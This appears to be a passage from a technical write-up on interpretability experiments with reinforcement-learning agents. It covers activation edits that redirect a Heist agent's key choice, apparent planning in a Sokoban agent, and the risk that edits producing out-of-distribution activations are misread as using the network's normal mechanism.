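In one test, the researcher placed the three keys and the gem at the ends of four corridors, with no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Behaviour alone would suggest that the agent values the blue key most, or that it has learned a fixed order and follows it even when it doesn't need to. If it values the blue key most, a researcher might expect to find part of the network devoted to blue keys.

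The activations suggested that the network was arranged differently. The researcher ran the agent along the same route four times, with a different object at the end each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, with similar patterns but different overall levels of activation. The average correlation between these patterns was 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

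Next, the researcher added the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 throughout the fourth layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The edits changed the agent's destination, but it could still find its way through the maze.

In ordinary play, negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they moved towards zero as it collected each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number to them may therefore make the network respond as it would later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

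This explanation fits the switch to green but not the other results. The red key comes later still, yet in the fourth layer the agent favoured it only after a negative shift. In the second layer, a positive shift of 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. The write-up acknowledges that it cannot fully explain the switch to red.

Researchers could also test whether the agent responds to the stage of the game without examining the network's internals. Heist shows the collected keys in the corner of the screen, so a researcher could add a blue key to that display while leaving the real one in the maze. An agent that values blue keys should still fetch the real one, while an agent that relies on the display to follow the key order should go for the green key. If the agent judges its progress from the keys left in the maze, this edit would not be enough to test the idea.

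Actions that look pointless can also have a use that is hard to see from behaviour alone. Agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, sometimes walk in circles. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) gave one such agent extra computing steps before each circle, as many as the circle would have taken, and 82.39% of the circles disappeared. The agent had apparently been using the time to plan. Later studies of the network's internals, summarised in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, found that it does plan, by searching both forwards and backwards. The maze mouse has no memory, so walking back and forth could not give it time to plan.

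### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can change an agent's behaviour by activating parts of the network that play no role in ordinary operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. A circuit assigns each set of four numbers to class A or class B. Three units process the numbers, and the circuit chooses A if their total output is above zero. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and outputs the result only if it is positive.

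The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit outputs zero for all four, so it never contributes to the choice of A. Now suppose a researcher wants to turn B into A, and adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first class-B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit's result is

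0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

The other two units output zero. The circuit now chooses A, as the researcher hoped, but entirely because of a unit that is normally inactive. Someone who saw only the change in output would wrongly conclude that the edit had worked through the mechanism the circuit usually uses to choose A.

The cheese vector is also a difference between two sets of activations, so it carries the same risk. Setting one activation to +5.5 does too. The risk is greater for the uniform shift in Heist because, although activations rise as the game goes on, there is no reason to expect every activation in a layer to rise by the same amount. When the researcher changed individual channels at one location, most of the edits that redirected the agent needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. These edits show what the network can do when activations are extreme,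 which may differ from how it normally chooses a key.

The write-up gives more weight to another experiment, which set activations to zero in three of the four corridors. The agent always went to the fourth, although nothing blocked the others. Zero is within the normal range, so this is better evidence. But a combination of values can be abnormal even if each value alone is normal. Activations in Heist usually approach zero after the agent has collected an object, whereas in this experiment the objects were still there.

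Resampling in the maze network has a milder form of this problem. All the substituted values come from real mazes, but the 11 channels may encode a different cheese location from the other 117.

Abnormal activations do not always invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods all produce them, but argue that they are harmless for many purposes if the abnormal part does not affect later layers. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a check based on this work. It measures how far an edited activation is from the distribution of normal activations, allowing for how the values usually vary together, and flags distances above 2. It then marks a flagged edit as suspicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs.

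The same check would be useful for the maze experiments, but a cutoff of 2 would be far too low. A channel has 256 values, and if they followed a bell-shaped distribution, even a typical unedited channel would be at a distance of about 16. The cutoff would have to be set using unedited runs.

Moving the real cheese avoids the difficulty, because the network computes all its activations from an image the game can produce. The maze may still be unlike those in training, but any unusual activation is then part of the policy's real response to it.
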